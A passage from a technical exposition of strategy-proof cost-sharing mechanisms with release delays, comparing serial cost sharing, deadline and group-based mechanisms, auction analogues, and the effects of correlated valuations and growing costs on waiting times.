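The guarantee on the total wait can be far worse than the mechanism's actual performance. With 500 people, a deadline of 0.01 and the U-shaped distribution Beta(0.5, 0.5), the simulated total wait is 1.935, which is close to the floor of 1.920.

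The proof that the total wait approaches r* bounds that wait by (1 + ε)r* + n e^(−2nβ²). Here a deadline of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of about 0.076, and β, the share of people with valuations between x*/(1 + ε) and x*, is about 0.017. With n = 500, the exponent is only −0.3, so the exponential is 0.74. The first term is then 2.07 and the failure term is about 370. The proof therefore guarantees that 500 people will wait no more than about 372 periods in total, when the worst conceivable total is 500.

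With the same ε, adding people at first increases the failure term, because the factor n grows faster than the exponential shrinks. The term peaks at over 600 at about 1,700 people and falls below 1 only at around 16,000. The theorem is still true, since the term does go to 0.

The failure term is large because the proof sets k to the average number of buyers at the ideal price, about 293 here. The number of willing people averages only about 301, which leaves little margin. The mechanism doesn't use this k, so the proof can use any other number instead. With k = 182, a person is willing if her valuation is at least 0.55, the average number of willing people is 234, and the failure term drops from about 370 to about 0.01.

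This corrects the estimate of the risk. There will almost certainly be enough payers to fund the project with one to spare, so a designer needn't worry about failures. It doesn't show that the total wait is near 1.935, because the proof also uses k to bound the wait. We know only that at least k people pay, so we have to assume that the other n − k wait until the deadline. With k = 182, that is 318 people waiting 0.01 each, and the proof guarantees only that the total wait is at most 3.19.

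A larger k counts more payers but leaves less margin. If we search over both d and k, the best guarantee this argument can give for 500 people is about 2.9, with a deadline near 0.011 and k near 243. For a deadline of 0.01, we can use two values of k, 182 to limit the risk of failure and 255 to count the payers. At least 255 people pay with probability 0.97 or more, which lowers the guarantee to 2.54. These bounds are useful, but to show that the mechanism is within 1% of the best possible, the designer needs the simulation and the floor.

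Setting k = 182 also doesn't help prove the limit theorem. If we keep k at the same share of the group and let the deadline shrink like 5/n, the guarantee converges to 3.18 as n grows, instead of to r* = 1.927. The proof needs a k close to the number of people who actually pay, and that choice gives poor bounds for groups of a few hundred.

A slower limit can be empty for any group that will ever exist. In the 2026 paper on sharing out surplus money, Guo derives an explicit guarantee for every n. The mechanism estimates a quantity that no one person can know, then estimates the error of that estimate, and repeats this for m rounds. It keeps at least the following share of the best possible welfare:

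1 − 2 × (1/Hₘ + 4m2ᵐ/n), where Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

More rounds shrink the first fraction and increase the second. Guo describes the guarantee as informative only for populations in the thousands. By this formula, it first exceeds 0 at about 10,300 people, with five rounds. An older mechanism of Guo's guarantees (n + 1)/(2n), which is just over half for every n, and the newer guarantee exceeds that only at about 150 trillion people. The theorem still settles whether the loss can vanish at all, a question open since 2012. For small groups Guo uses different methods, and the exact best mechanism is known only for up to five people.

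### Floors for small groups from a linear program

Guo and colleagues computed their 2020 floors to judge how far serial cost sharing is from the best mechanism, even for ten people. They used linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a sum when the constraints are also sums. It finds the true minimum rather than just a good candidate.

The obvious linear program would have an unknown delay and an unknown payment for every person in every possible set of reports. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle* (2019) notes that mechanism design problems with finitely many possible reports can always be written as linear programs. But the number of unknowns grows very quickly with the number of people. That paper needs M⁴ unknowns to place a facility for three people on a circle with M points. With 20 possible valuations per person, five people can submit 3.2 million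 sets of reports, and ten people can submit about ten trillion.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by following a single person and averaging over everyone else. They divide the range of valuations into H equal segments. The unknowns are her average wait and average payment at each grid point, and the probability that the group doesn't build, so there are about 2H of them however large the group is. The program minimises her average wait subject to these constraints:

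- Her average wait never rises as her valuation rises, which is the first half of Myerson's rule.
- Her payment at each grid point lies between two sums that bracket Myerson's integral.
- Her average payment is (1 − failure probability)/n, up to the rounding of the grid.
- Her average wait is at least the failure probability, because she waits for the whole period whenever the group doesn't build.

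Every permitted mechanism satisfies all four constraints, so its expected total wait is at least n times the minimum. As in the proof of the floor r*, payments have to cover the cost only on average, so the floor may be too low but not too high. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) applies the same principle to a group choosing between options. With two people, two options and three possible levels of valuation, it proves that the loss is at least 1/7, and finer levels raise this floor above 0.2.

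The floor for the longest wait uses the cutoff method described earlier and may be somewhat too high.

Guo and colleagues compared the floors with serial cost sharing and with a group-based mechanism that doesn't need to know the distribution. These are their results for evenly spread valuations:

| People | Longest wait: group-based | Longest wait: serial cost sharing | Longest wait: floor | Total wait: group-based | Total wait: serial cost sharing | Total wait: floor |
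|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 2.67 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 3.01 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

They conclude that serial cost sharing is fairly close to optimal in many cases. For ten people, that is a reasonable description of the total wait, which is 1.13 against 0.89, but not of the longest wait, which is 0.65 against 0.29, more than twice as long. Serial cost sharing looks better when few people have valuations near zero. If ten people's valuations follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, its longest wait is 0.15 against a floor of 0.11, and its total wait is 0.17 against 0.14.

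The first row checks the program. A lone person whose valuation is below 1 cannot fund a project that costs 1, so she waits for the whole period under any mechanism. The true minimum delay is therefore 1, but the program returns 0.89.

The grid accounts for the difference. For evenly spread valuations we can solve the same averaged problem exactly. Consider a mechanism that treats people alike, and let T be one person's expected wait. Her waits and payments are the same on average as if she faced a random price x for the whole period, between 0 (she always gets it at once) and 1 (she never does). She refuses a price x with probability x, so the average of x is T. Her expected payment is the average of x(1 − x), which is at most T(1 − T) because the curve x(1 − x) bends downwards. The n payments have to add up, on average, to 1 minus the failure probability, and the failure probability is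 at most T. Therefore

1 − T ≤ n × T(1 − T).

Either T is 1 or T is at least 1/n, and in both cases the total wait is at least 1. This holds for a group of any size, and it replaces all four of the program's lower bounds on the total wait with 1. The total under serial cost sharing is then at most 13% above the best possible total for ten people, and at most 41% above it for five.

### Several deadlines, and sequences of offers

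A floor doesn't show that a better mechanism exists, so Guo and colleagues' 2023 paper also looks for one in two wider families of mechanisms, for groups of three and five.

The first, a *multiple deadline mechanism* M(d₁, …, dₙ), gives each person i her own deadline dᵢ, fixed before anyone reports, and otherwise follows the rules of M(d). It is strategy-proof for the same reason as M(d). Guo and colleagues find the best deadlines by searching all combinations on a computer, which is possible only for tiny groups.

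Unequal deadlines help when valuations take only two values. Suppose each of three people values the project at 0 or 1, with equal probability. Under serial cost sharing, everyone with a valuation of 0 waits for the whole period, so the expected total wait is 1.5. Now set the deadlines to 1, 1 and 0. The third person never pays, and gets the project at once if either of the other two will fund it. The project fails only if the first two both have valuations of 0, and the expected total wait falls to 1.25. Deadlines of 1, 0 and 0 do better on the longest wait. The outcome then depends only on the first person's valuation, and the expected longest wait is 0.5, compared with 0.875 under serial cost sharing. The search found 1.253 and 0.50, so it almost certainly arrived at these two mechanisms.

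The second family is the *sequential unanimous mechanism*, which extends Ohseto's largest unanimous mechanisms. It is a list of packages, each naming a payment and a release time for every person. The coordinator goes down the list and carries out the first package that everybody accepts. If there is none, the group doesn't build. A person accepts if the package is worth at least what she would pay, so her decision depends on her *unit price*, which is her payment divided by the length of time she gets.

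Mechanisms in this family are not strategy-proof in general, because a person may reject a package in the hope of a better one further down the list. Guo and colleagues note that they are strategy-proof if the list has a single package, or if each person's unit price and release time never fall from one package to the next, so that nobody gains by holding out.

To search the family they used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 200 random one-package mechanisms and runs for 200 rounds. In each round it takes the better half, swaps stretches of the lists between pairs, and sometimes worsens one person's offer in a copy of a package that it inserts further down, or changes a package by up to 10%. The algorithm then discards mechanisms that might reward lying, and it does so in one of two ways. The strict filter keeps only lists in which no unit price or release time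 ever falls. The loose filter draws 200 random groups, tries one random lie for each person, and discards a mechanism if any of the lies pays. These are the total waits:

| Valuations | People | Serial cost sharing | One deadline | Several deadlines | Sequence, strict filter | Sequence, loose filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 3 | 1.605 | 1.605 | 1.605 | 1.605 | 1.605 |
| Even spread | 5 | 1.415 | 1.415 | 1.415 | 1.503 | 1.462 |
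| 0 or 1, equally likely | 3 | 1.498 | 1.499 | 1.253 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 | 2.523 | 2.106 | 1.711 | 1.867 | 1.146 |
| 0 or 0.8, equally likely | 3 | 1.873 | 1.873 | 1.873 | 1.873 | 1.699 |
| 0 or 0.8, equally likely | 5 | 2.667 | 2.323 | 2.248 | 2.845 | 2.432 |

When valuations are evenly spread, no mechanism has a shorter total wait than serial cost sharing. For the longest wait among five people, a single deadline does slightly better than serial cost sharing (0.662 against 0.678), and separate deadlines do no better than a single one. When each valuation takes one of two values, the wider families of mechanisms often do much better than a single deadline.

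The genetic algorithm doesn't reliably find the best member of its own family. Serial cost sharing is a sequential unanimous mechanism, but for five people with evenly spread valuations, the algorithm's result had a longer total wait than serial cost sharing. The case where valuations are 0 or 1 shows how much the algorithm can miss. One mechanism in the family offers the whole cost to the first person. If she accepts, everyone gets the project at once. If she refuses, she gets nothing and the offer passes to the second person, and so on. The expected total wait is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.875 for three people and 0.969 for five.

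No permitted mechanism can do better than this. Raising each unit of money requires at least one unit of waiting, and the group has to raise the money in every case except the one where all valuations are 0. Not building in any other case makes somebody who would have paid wait for nothing, which adds more waiting than it avoids. For three people, the algorithm found this optimum to within simulation noise. For five, it stopped at 1.146 with the loose filter and at 1.867, nearly twice the minimum, with the strict one.

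Another drawback of the strict filter is that someone who turns down a positive price can't get free access later, as she can under a single deadline, because her unit price would then fall to 0. The row for three people with valuations of 0 or 0.8 shows the effect on waiting. If all three value the project, each pays 1/3. If only two do, they pay 1/2 each and the third gets it free after 5/12 of the period. When those are the only possible valuations, nobody gains by lying. A person with valuation 0.8 who pretends to have 0 gets 0.8 × 7/12, or 0.467, the same as she has left after paying 1/3. The total wait is about 1.656, against 1.873 for every mechanism in the table with a proof of strategy-proofness. The strict filter rejects this list of offers, while the loose filter let the algorithm get close to it, with a total wait of 1.699.

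But passing the loose filter is only evidence that a mechanism is truthful. Guo and colleagues tested the final mechanisms again on 10,000 random groups, and between 79% and 100% of the mechanisms survived, depending on the distribution and the measure. They describe the survivors as *probably* truthful. With three people, that test tries 30,000 random lies. If one random lie in 10,000 benefits the liar, a mechanism has about a 5% chance of passing, and testing a whole population of candidates makes it more likely that an untruthful one gets through. Real people also don't choose their lies at random. Someone who knows the list of packages will look for the one false report that helps her.

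Evidence from the related problem of sharing out surplus money suggests that random tests can make a mechanism's worst case look much better than it is. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the worst case of a mechanism for ten people in two ways. Across 10,000 random sets of valuations, the group always kept at least 0.765 of the best possible welfare. An exact search by mixed integer programming, which can prove that it has reached the worst case, found valuations for which the group kept only 0.685.

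Sampling can support a more precise claim than "probably truthful". *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) shows how to calculate, from a sample of valuations, a number γ such that, with a chosen level of confidence, no misreport gains anybody more than γ on average. A buyers' club might accept a γ of 0.001. Strategy-proofness in this model is a stronger requirement. The waits in the loose-filter column are calculated on the assumption that everybody is honest.

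## Checking the assumptions about valuations: independence and a known distribution

The proofs about the longest wait and the total wait assume that valuations are independent draws from one distribution and that the designer knows this distribution. M(d) stays strategy-proof and budget-balanced even if both assumptions are false. But the waits can then be long, because everybody waits for the whole period if the mechanism never collects enough money.

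### A shock that everyone shares

Suppose that with probability 0.05 the software vendor releases a free fix before the sale, making news of the bug worthless to everyone. Otherwise valuations are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After a fix, voluntary participation rules out any payment, and without payments the group can't build, so everyone's delay is 1. The expected longest wait is therefore at least 0.05 under every permitted mechanism, however large the group is. The expected total wait for n people is at least 0.05n, or 25 periods for 500 people.

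So the loss no longer vanishes, but M(d) is still close to the best possible. The constraints apply to every set of reports, so the earlier lower bounds hold separately for the 95% of groups without a fix, and a short deadline nearly achieves them in those groups. The 0.05 also overstates the harm, since people lose nothing by waiting for something worthless.

A shock that only halves valuations is more dangerous. Suppose there is an equal chance that everybody's valuation is evenly spread between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 0.5. In the high case R* is 1/4, so the deadline has to be longer than about 4/n. In the low case R* is the maximum of x(1 − 2x), which is 1/8, so the deadline has to be longer than about 8/n. If the deadline is between 4/n and 8/n, the project gets funded in the high case but not in the low one. Funding then fails about half the time, and the expected longest wait is about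 0.5 however large the group is.

A designer can make this mistake while knowing exactly how valuations are distributed across people. Pooling the records of many past groups would show three quarters of valuations below 0.5 and one quarter above. For that distribution R* is 1/6, which suggests a deadline slightly above 6/n, say 7/n. If 5,000 people drew their valuations independently from it, the failure probability would be below about 10⁻²³ by Hoeffding's inequality, but the true failure probability is about 1/2.

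A deadline of 10/n works in both cases. For 500 people the deadline is 0.02, and the failure probability is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ even in the low case. However, people in the high case wait 0.02 when 0.01 would have been enough.

*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) studies the same kind of shock for a project that nobody can be kept from using and whose cost rises with the size of the group. When valuations are independent, the average valuation in a large group is almost certain to be near its expected value, so a planner who decides in advance whether to build loses very little. With a common shock, the average settles near a value that depends on the shock, and the loss from deciding in advance stays substantial however large the group is.

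But a large group's reports reveal the shock. Hellwig examines the Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which people pay an equal share of the cost and anyone whose report changes the decision pays extra. It always makes the efficient decision, and the surplus money it collects goes to zero in probability as the group grows, even with the shock. The result doesn't carry over directly to release delays, because Hellwig lets the mechanism charge people more than the project is worth to them. But it suggests that the deadline should depend on what people report.

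### Tail bounds for weaker dependence

When the designer knows the possible shocks, Hoeffding's inequality still applies given each shock, and the overall failure probability is the average across shocks. Other kinds of dependence need a different adjustment.

*Clusters.* Suppose the 500 people of the running example are the subsidiaries of 100 firms, five per firm, and subsidiaries of the same firm share one valuation. The number of willing people is now a sum of 100 independent quantities, each equal to 0 or 5, so in effect the group has 100 members. Hoeffding's exponent falls from 10 to 2, and the bound rises from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.135. The exact probability is about 0.027. If the clusters stay the same size while the group grows, both limit theorems still hold, since the bound still shrinks exponentially.

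Chernoff's bound still holds when people's answers are dependent, provided they can be put in some order where each person is willing with probability at least p, whatever the people before her answered. The proof multiplies one factor per person, and each new factor still averages at most 1 − p + p e^(−λ) given the earlier answers. A common shock breaks this condition, because a long run of refusals makes the bad case more likely, and with it another refusal.

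*Small correlations.* If the willingness of any two people has correlation ρ, the number of willing people has variance np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality then gives a bound of 0.29 for the running example, up from 0.048. Adding people hardly helps, because the bound tends to 0.24 as the group grows with k at half its size. The bound goes to zero only if ρ does, and then the longest wait still vanishes. For the total wait to vanish as well, the probability of failure must fall faster than 1/n, because the total counts a failure n times.

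If valuations are correlated in a way that treats everyone alike and doesn't change as the group grows, the correlation amounts to a common shock. Hellwig points out that an infinite sequence of valuations whose joint distribution doesn't change when we relabel the people is equivalent to independent draws given some shared random variable.

### A deadline set for the wrong distribution

Now suppose valuations are independent again, but the designer is wrong about their distribution. The designer expects valuations evenly spread between 0 and 1 and sets d = 0.01 for 500 people, but they are actually evenly spread between 0 and 0.5.

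The project can go ahead only if, for some k, at least k people value it at 100/k or more. The expected number of such people comes closest to k near k = 316, where it is about 184. The standard deviation is about 11, so the number would have to be some 12 standard deviations above its mean to reach 316. Chernoff's inequality bounds the chance that at least k people are willing, and adding these bounds over every possible k puts the chance of building below 10⁻²⁸.

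When the deadline is too short, concentration makes a shortfall of payers nearly certain, just as it makes enough payers nearly certain when the deadline is long enough. If the designer keeps shortening the deadline in proportion to 5/n as the group grows, the chance of getting enough payers shrinks exponentially. If the designer leaves the deadline at 0.01, the group can fund the project once it has comfortably more than 800 members.

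The condition for a large group is that n × d × R* exceeds 1, where R* is calculated from the true distribution of valuations. With 500 people and d = 0.01, R* has to exceed 0.2. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, R* is exactly 0.2 and the condition fails. A designer who overestimated every valuation by a quarter, and so assumed an even spread between 0 and 1, would wrongly conclude that it holds.

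Setting the deadline too short is much worse than setting it too long. A deadline twice as long as necessary doubles the longest wait, from 0.01 to 0.02 in this example, while a deadline half as long as necessary raises it to 1. Someone unsure of the distribution should therefore err towards a long deadline, but that requires knowing at least a lower limit on R*.

### Reading the deadline off the reports

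Guo and colleagues also design mechanisms that use no distribution at all. The natural idea is to wait for the reports and choose the shortest deadline at which some group would pay. Write v₁, v₂, … for the valuations from highest to lowest. The top k people will split the cost of the time before d if d × vₖ is at least 1/k, so the shortest deadline is

D* = 1/(the largest value of k × vₖ).

The denominator is the most that the group could raise by selling access for the whole period at a single price. In the example with valuations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.26 and 0.26, the products are 0.9, 1.6, 0.78 and 1.04, so D* is 1/1.6 = 0.625. The *optimal deadline mechanism* gives payers access to the project immediately and everyone else access at time D*. If the largest product is below 1, the group doesn't build.

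This is the coordinator's rule from the opening example. It isn't strategy-proof, because one payer could halve her share by reporting 0.26. The lie works because it lengthens the deadline, which payers don't have to wait for, and a longer wait leads more people to share the cost with them.

The mechanism is still useful as a benchmark because Guo and colleagues prove that it is *undominated*. This means that no strategy-proof mechanism with voluntary participation has waits that are at most as long for every set of reports and shorter for some. The central step shows why 0.625 can't be reduced. Suppose the valuations are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, and a rival mechanism, whose waits are never longer than the benchmark's, gives the last two people the project at time t. If the third person's valuation were 0.533 instead of 0, the benchmark would charge the first three people 1/3 each and none of them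 would wait. The rival must therefore also sell her immediate access at 1/3, which leaves her 0.2 better off. If she reported 0 instead, she would get 0.533 × (1 − t) for free, which is more than 0.2 whenever t is below 0.625, so she would gain by misreporting.

Being undominated is a weak kind of optimality, because another mechanism may still do much better on the reports that are likely to occur. For example, with 500 people and bell-curve valuations (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1), D* is about 0.006, which is hundreds of times the expected longest wait under plain serial cost sharing.

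### Taking each half's deadline from the other half

To make the idea strategy-proof, Guo and colleagues separate the people who determine a deadline from the people who face it. Their *group-based optimal deadline mechanism* works like this:

1. Toss a fair coin for each person to assign her to the left or the right half.
2. Calculate the optimal deadline of each half from its own reports, taking 1 if the half can't fund the project. Call them D_L and D_R.
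3. Run serial cost sharing in the left half for the time before D_R, and in the right half for the time before D_L. Anyone who doesn't pay gets the project free at the deadline her half faces.

No agent can change the deadline she faces, so honesty is optimal for the same reason as under a fixed deadline. The budget balances because only one half pays. If D_L is shorter than D_R, the left half could have funded the project with deadline D_L. It now faces D_R and is buying a longer stretch of time, so its cost sharing succeeds. The right half faces D_L, which is shorter than the shortest deadline it can fund, so its cost sharing fails and it free-rides. If both deadlines are 1 because neither half can raise the money, the group doesn't build.

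For the four people above, the project goes ahead only if the top two land in the same half, which happens half the time. If the other two are also in that half, all four pay 0.25 and nobody waits. If the other two are both in the opposite half, they get the project at time 0.625. If they are split, the one in the same half as the top two never gets it. The expected longest wait is about 0.83, compared with 0.625 under the benchmark.

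### Why the expected longest wait is at most four times the benchmark

The proof compares the two mechanisms for one fixed set of valuations and averages only over the coin tosses, so it does not assume that valuations are independent or follow any distribution.

1. Suppose the benchmark has k payers and the lowest of them has valuation v. Then D* = 1/(kv). If at least one person doesn't pay, the longest wait under the benchmark is D*.
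2. A half that receives j of these k payers could split the cost among them with a deadline of 1/(jv), which is (k/j) × D*. Its own optimal deadline is at most that.
3. A half that receives none of them has a deadline of at most 1. Valuations are at most 1, so D* is at least 1/k, and a deadline of 1 is at most k × D*.
4. Nobody waits longer than the later of the two deadlines. With j now standing for the smaller of the two halves' counts of payers, the longest wait is at most k/max(1, j) times D*.
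5. Average this factor over all the ways the coins can fall.

Guo and colleagues prove that the average is at most 4 for k of 50 or more and check smaller values by computer. The average peaks at about 3.44 with five payers, then falls to 2.95 with ten and about 2.2 with a hundred. In a large group the coins divide the payers almost evenly, so each half has about half the money and the factor approaches 2.

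The factor is an average over the coin tosses, so an unlucky split can give a worse result. With five payers, there is a 3/8 chance that one half receives at most one of them, and the bound is then 5.

In their first paper on release delays, Guo and colleagues state that no valuation may exceed the cost of the project. If one person valued the project at 10 and everyone else at 0, the benchmark's wait would be 0.1, but the non-payers in her half would face the other half's deadline of 1. They defend the condition for bugs too expensive for any single buyer, and the later paper builds it into the model.

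The other condition is that at least one person is a free rider under the benchmark. If everybody pays under the benchmark, its longest wait is 0. No multiple of 0 can bound the longest wait under the group-based mechanism, because somebody has to wait whenever the coins put people in both halves. Guo and colleagues expect real groups to include people who hardly care about the project, and they suggest adding members who are determined not to contribute.

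For the total wait, the factor is 8, provided that at least half the group are free riders under the benchmark. The benchmark's total wait is (n − k) × D*, since n − k people wait until D*. Under the group-based mechanism, at most n people wait at most 4D* each on average. The ratio is therefore at most 4n/(n − k), which is at most 8 if k is no more than n/2. Both papers print "at least 8" here, but it should be "at most 8", which is what the argument shows. The guarantee weakens quickly when most people pay. Under the bell curve, about 86% of people are payers at the benchmark's deadline, and the same formula gives a factor of about 29.

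Even a small multiple of this benchmark can be a long total wait. In a large group with evenly spread valuations, half the people pay under the benchmark and the other half wait 4/n each, for a total of 2. Under the group-based mechanism, about three quarters of the people wait 8/n each, for a total of 6. The total under serial cost sharing is about 1.

So the split helps keep the longest wait from growing too long. The table gives the approximate expected longest wait for 500 people when valuations are spread evenly from 0 to different upper limits.

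| Highest possible valuation | M(0.01) | M(0.02) | Group-based | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.065 | 0.031 |

A designer who knows the distribution, or is sure that the limit is either 1 or 0.5, does better with a fixed deadline. The group-based mechanism is the only strategy-proof one in the table that handles all three rows. It also handles a common shock, since both halves experience the same one. In small groups, this robustness isn't worth the delay, as the simulated waits for up to ten people showed.

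### Auctions that split the bidders

Auction designers found the same device earlier. A seller of a digital good, such as a film that can be copied at no cost, wants to charge everyone the price that raises the most money, but doesn't know the distribution of valuations. A price calculated from all the bids would tempt people to bid low.

One answer is to offer each bidder the price that would raise the most money from everyone else's bids. In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues show that this rule raises the most possible money in the limit when bids are independent draws from one bounded distribution, but that it can fail badly on particular bids. Suppose 50 people bid 20 and 950 people bid 1. For each high bidder, the other bids would raise 999 at a price of 1 and 980 at a price of 20, so the high bidder pays 1. For each low bidder, the other bids would raise 999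 at a price of 1 and 1,000 at a price of 20, so the low bidder is offered 20 and declines. The auction raises 50, while a single price of either 1 or 20 would have raised 1,000.

A limit theorem falls short of a guarantee for the group at hand in the same way. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful auction avoids such failures, so they use random splits. In the problem with delays, giving each person her own deadline is also unsuitable because people who share one cost equally need to be buying the same stretch of time. With random splits, everyone in a half faces the same deadline.

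The best-known split auction, the random sampling optimal price auction, assigns bidders to two sets by coin toss, finds the best single price for each set and offers it to the other. Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013), in *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods*, prove that it raises on average at least 1/4.68 of the most that a single price could raise from two or more buyers. The previous proof gave 1/15. The guarantee rises to 1/4 when at least six bids are at or above the best price, and to 1/3.52 as the number of such bids goes to infinity. Even then, the fraction stays below 1/2.65 for some sets of bids, so in the worst case a large number of buyers doesn't bring the auction close to the most that a single price could raise.

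The benchmark requires two buyers because no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed fraction of the revenue when all of it comes from the highest bidder. The cap on valuations serves the same purpose in the model with delays.

Another auction by Goldberg and colleagues is more similar to the group-based mechanism. It calculates the most that a single price could raise from each half of the bidders, then tries to collect that sum from the other half by serial cost sharing. Only the half that could raise more can meet its target, so the auction earns the smaller of the two sums. The longest wait under the group-based mechanism is 1 divided by that smaller sum, as long as both halves could fund the project.

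### How many valuations a designer needs to see

Instead of splitting the group, a designer could estimate R* from past valuations and set a fixed deadline. The deadline is proportional to 1/R*, so the percentage error in the estimate determines the percentage error in the deadline.

Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*, settle, up to constant factors, how many sampled valuations are needed to find a price that raises at least a share 1 − ε of the maximum. The answer depends on the type of distribution:

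- For distributions with a *monotone hazard rate*, about ε^(−3/2) samples are enough. In these, the higher the price a person has already accepted, the likelier she is to refuse a small further increase. Even spreads and bell curves belong here.
- For *regular* distributions, whose virtual value never falls as the valuation rises, it takes about ε⁻³.
- With no assumption about the distribution, no number of samples is enough.

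Both counts also grow with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a bad price. Leaving constants aside, a 10% error takes about 30 samples in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and a 1% error takes 1,000 and a million. The impossible case arises because a few people may account for nearly all the money. If they are one person in a thousand, a sample of 100 will probably miss them all.

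The problem is easier when valuations lie between 0 and 1 and the error is a fixed amount instead of a percentage. According to *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (2026), about ε⁻² samples are then enough for every distribution. This helps if R* is around 0.25 but not if it is 0.001, since an error of 0.01 would be ten times R*.

These counts allow for the worst distribution at each sample size. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, fix one distribution and study how fast the learned price improves. For bounded valuations, the lost revenue shrinks faster than 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, and it shrinks almost exponentially if valuations take only separate values such as whole cents. But the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so a designer with 200 samples can't use these rates to set a safe deadline.

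A club that stores only who accepted which price has less information than one that stores valuations. Jin and colleagues prove that no fixed number of such yes-or-no answers guarantees a price within a fraction ε of the best, even when valuations are evenly spread, because the seller doesn't know whether to start at 1 or at a millionth. Once the seller has a single full valuation, about ε⁻² answers are enough for distributions with a monotone hazard rate and about ε⁻³ for regular distributions.

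M(d) does collect full valuations, but if a club uses its members' reports to set the next deadline, some members have a reason to misreport. A regular payer gains from a longer deadline next time, because more people then share the cost, and she can get one by reporting a low valuation now. The designer can avoid this by taking the sample from people who won't face the deadline, as the coin toss does within a single sale.

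## Checking how the cost grows with the group

Both limit theorems keep the cost of the project at 1 while the number of people goes to infinity. A limit describes a sequence of groups, so we must also specify how the cost changes as the group grows. A fixed cost suits a single piece of information, whose price need not depend on how many people will read it. Economists studying public goods have often let the cost rise with the group, and some of their limit results are the opposite.

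### The deadline for a project that costs C(n)

Guo and colleagues don't consider a growing cost, so the following rule is not in their papers, but it follows from a small change to the argument for the longest wait.

Suppose a group of n people faces a cost of C(n). Under M(d), each of k payers now pays C(n)/k, and a person with valuation v accepts if d × v is at least that much. The best single price raises nR* on average when the group sells the whole period, and d × nR* when it sells only the time before d. This has to exceed the cost, so the deadline must be longer than

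C(n)/(nR*).

With a margin s on top, and q again standing for the share of people who would pay the best price, the bound becomes

expected longest wait ≤ (1 + s) × C(n)/(nR*) + e^(−2n(qs/(1 + s))²).

The exponential in Hoeffding's bound doesn't contain C(n). If the cost and the deadline rise in the same proportion, everyone's decision stays the same. For example, suppose 500 people have evenly spread valuations and the cost is 50. With a deadline of 0.5 and k = 200, the price is 0.25, and people with valuations of 0.5 or more accept. The bound on the risk of too few payers is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in the running example with a cost of 1, but the wait for people who don't pay rises from a hundredth of the period to half of it.

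No permitted mechanism can avoid this. The argument that treats a person's delay as sold in slices also applies here, and it shows that a person with valuation 0 must wait on average at least (1 − failure probability) × C(n)/(nR*).

So the wait vanishes if C(n) grows more slowly than n. The table covers three sequences of groups with evenly spread valuations, all of which include the group of 500 with a cost of 1. Each entry is the shortest deadline that covers the cost on average.

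| People | Cost stays at 1 | Cost grows like √n | Cost grows like n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.008 |
| 50,000 | 0.00008 | 0.0008 | 0.008 |

The wait can also vanish too slowly for the proof to matter in practice. If the cost is n/ln n, the deadline has to be 0.43 for 10,000 people and still has to be 0.19 for a billion.

If the cost is 0.1 per head, the deadline stays at 0.4 at every group size. Above 0.25 per head, the deadline would have to exceed 1, and there is no more time than that to sell. For example, with 500 people and a cost of 150, the most promising price is about 0.55. The group would need 274 payers at that price, but on average only 226 people accept, which is more than four standard deviations too few.

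### Why one person's influence fades

Most of the economic literature starts with projects that nobody can be kept from using. Everybody gets such a project at the same time or not at all, so a person's report matters to her only if it changes whether the group builds. Myerson's rule applies with the probability of building in place of the delay, so she pays at most her valuation times the amount her report raises that probability.

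That rise is small in a large group. Suppose 501 people build if at least 251 of them report 0.5 or more, and each person independently reports that much with probability 1/2. One person's report changes the outcome only if exactly 250 of the other 500 report 0.5 or more, which has probability 0.036. With 50,001 people and the same majority rule, the probability is 0.0036. The number of others who report 0.5 or more typically varies over a range whose width grows like √n, so the chance that it is exactly half of them shrinks like 1/√n.

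Each of n people will therefore pay on the order of 1/√n, and the whole group on the order of √n. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) proves that when valuations are drawn independently from one distribution, no strategy-proof mechanism with voluntary participation can raise more than order √n on average. For evenly spread valuations, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about 0.23√n. With the same valuations, a group that can exclude people or make them wait can raise 0.25n.

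| People | Cost at 0.1 per head | Most the group can raise with exclusion | Most it can raise without | Highest chance of building without exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 125 | 5.2 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 12,500 | 52 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 230 | 0.0023 |

The last column divides the money by the cost. This ratio limits how often the group can build, because average payments have to be at least the cost times the probability of building. The average valuation is 0.5, so in all three rows the project is worth about five times what it costs.

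### The dividing line without exclusion

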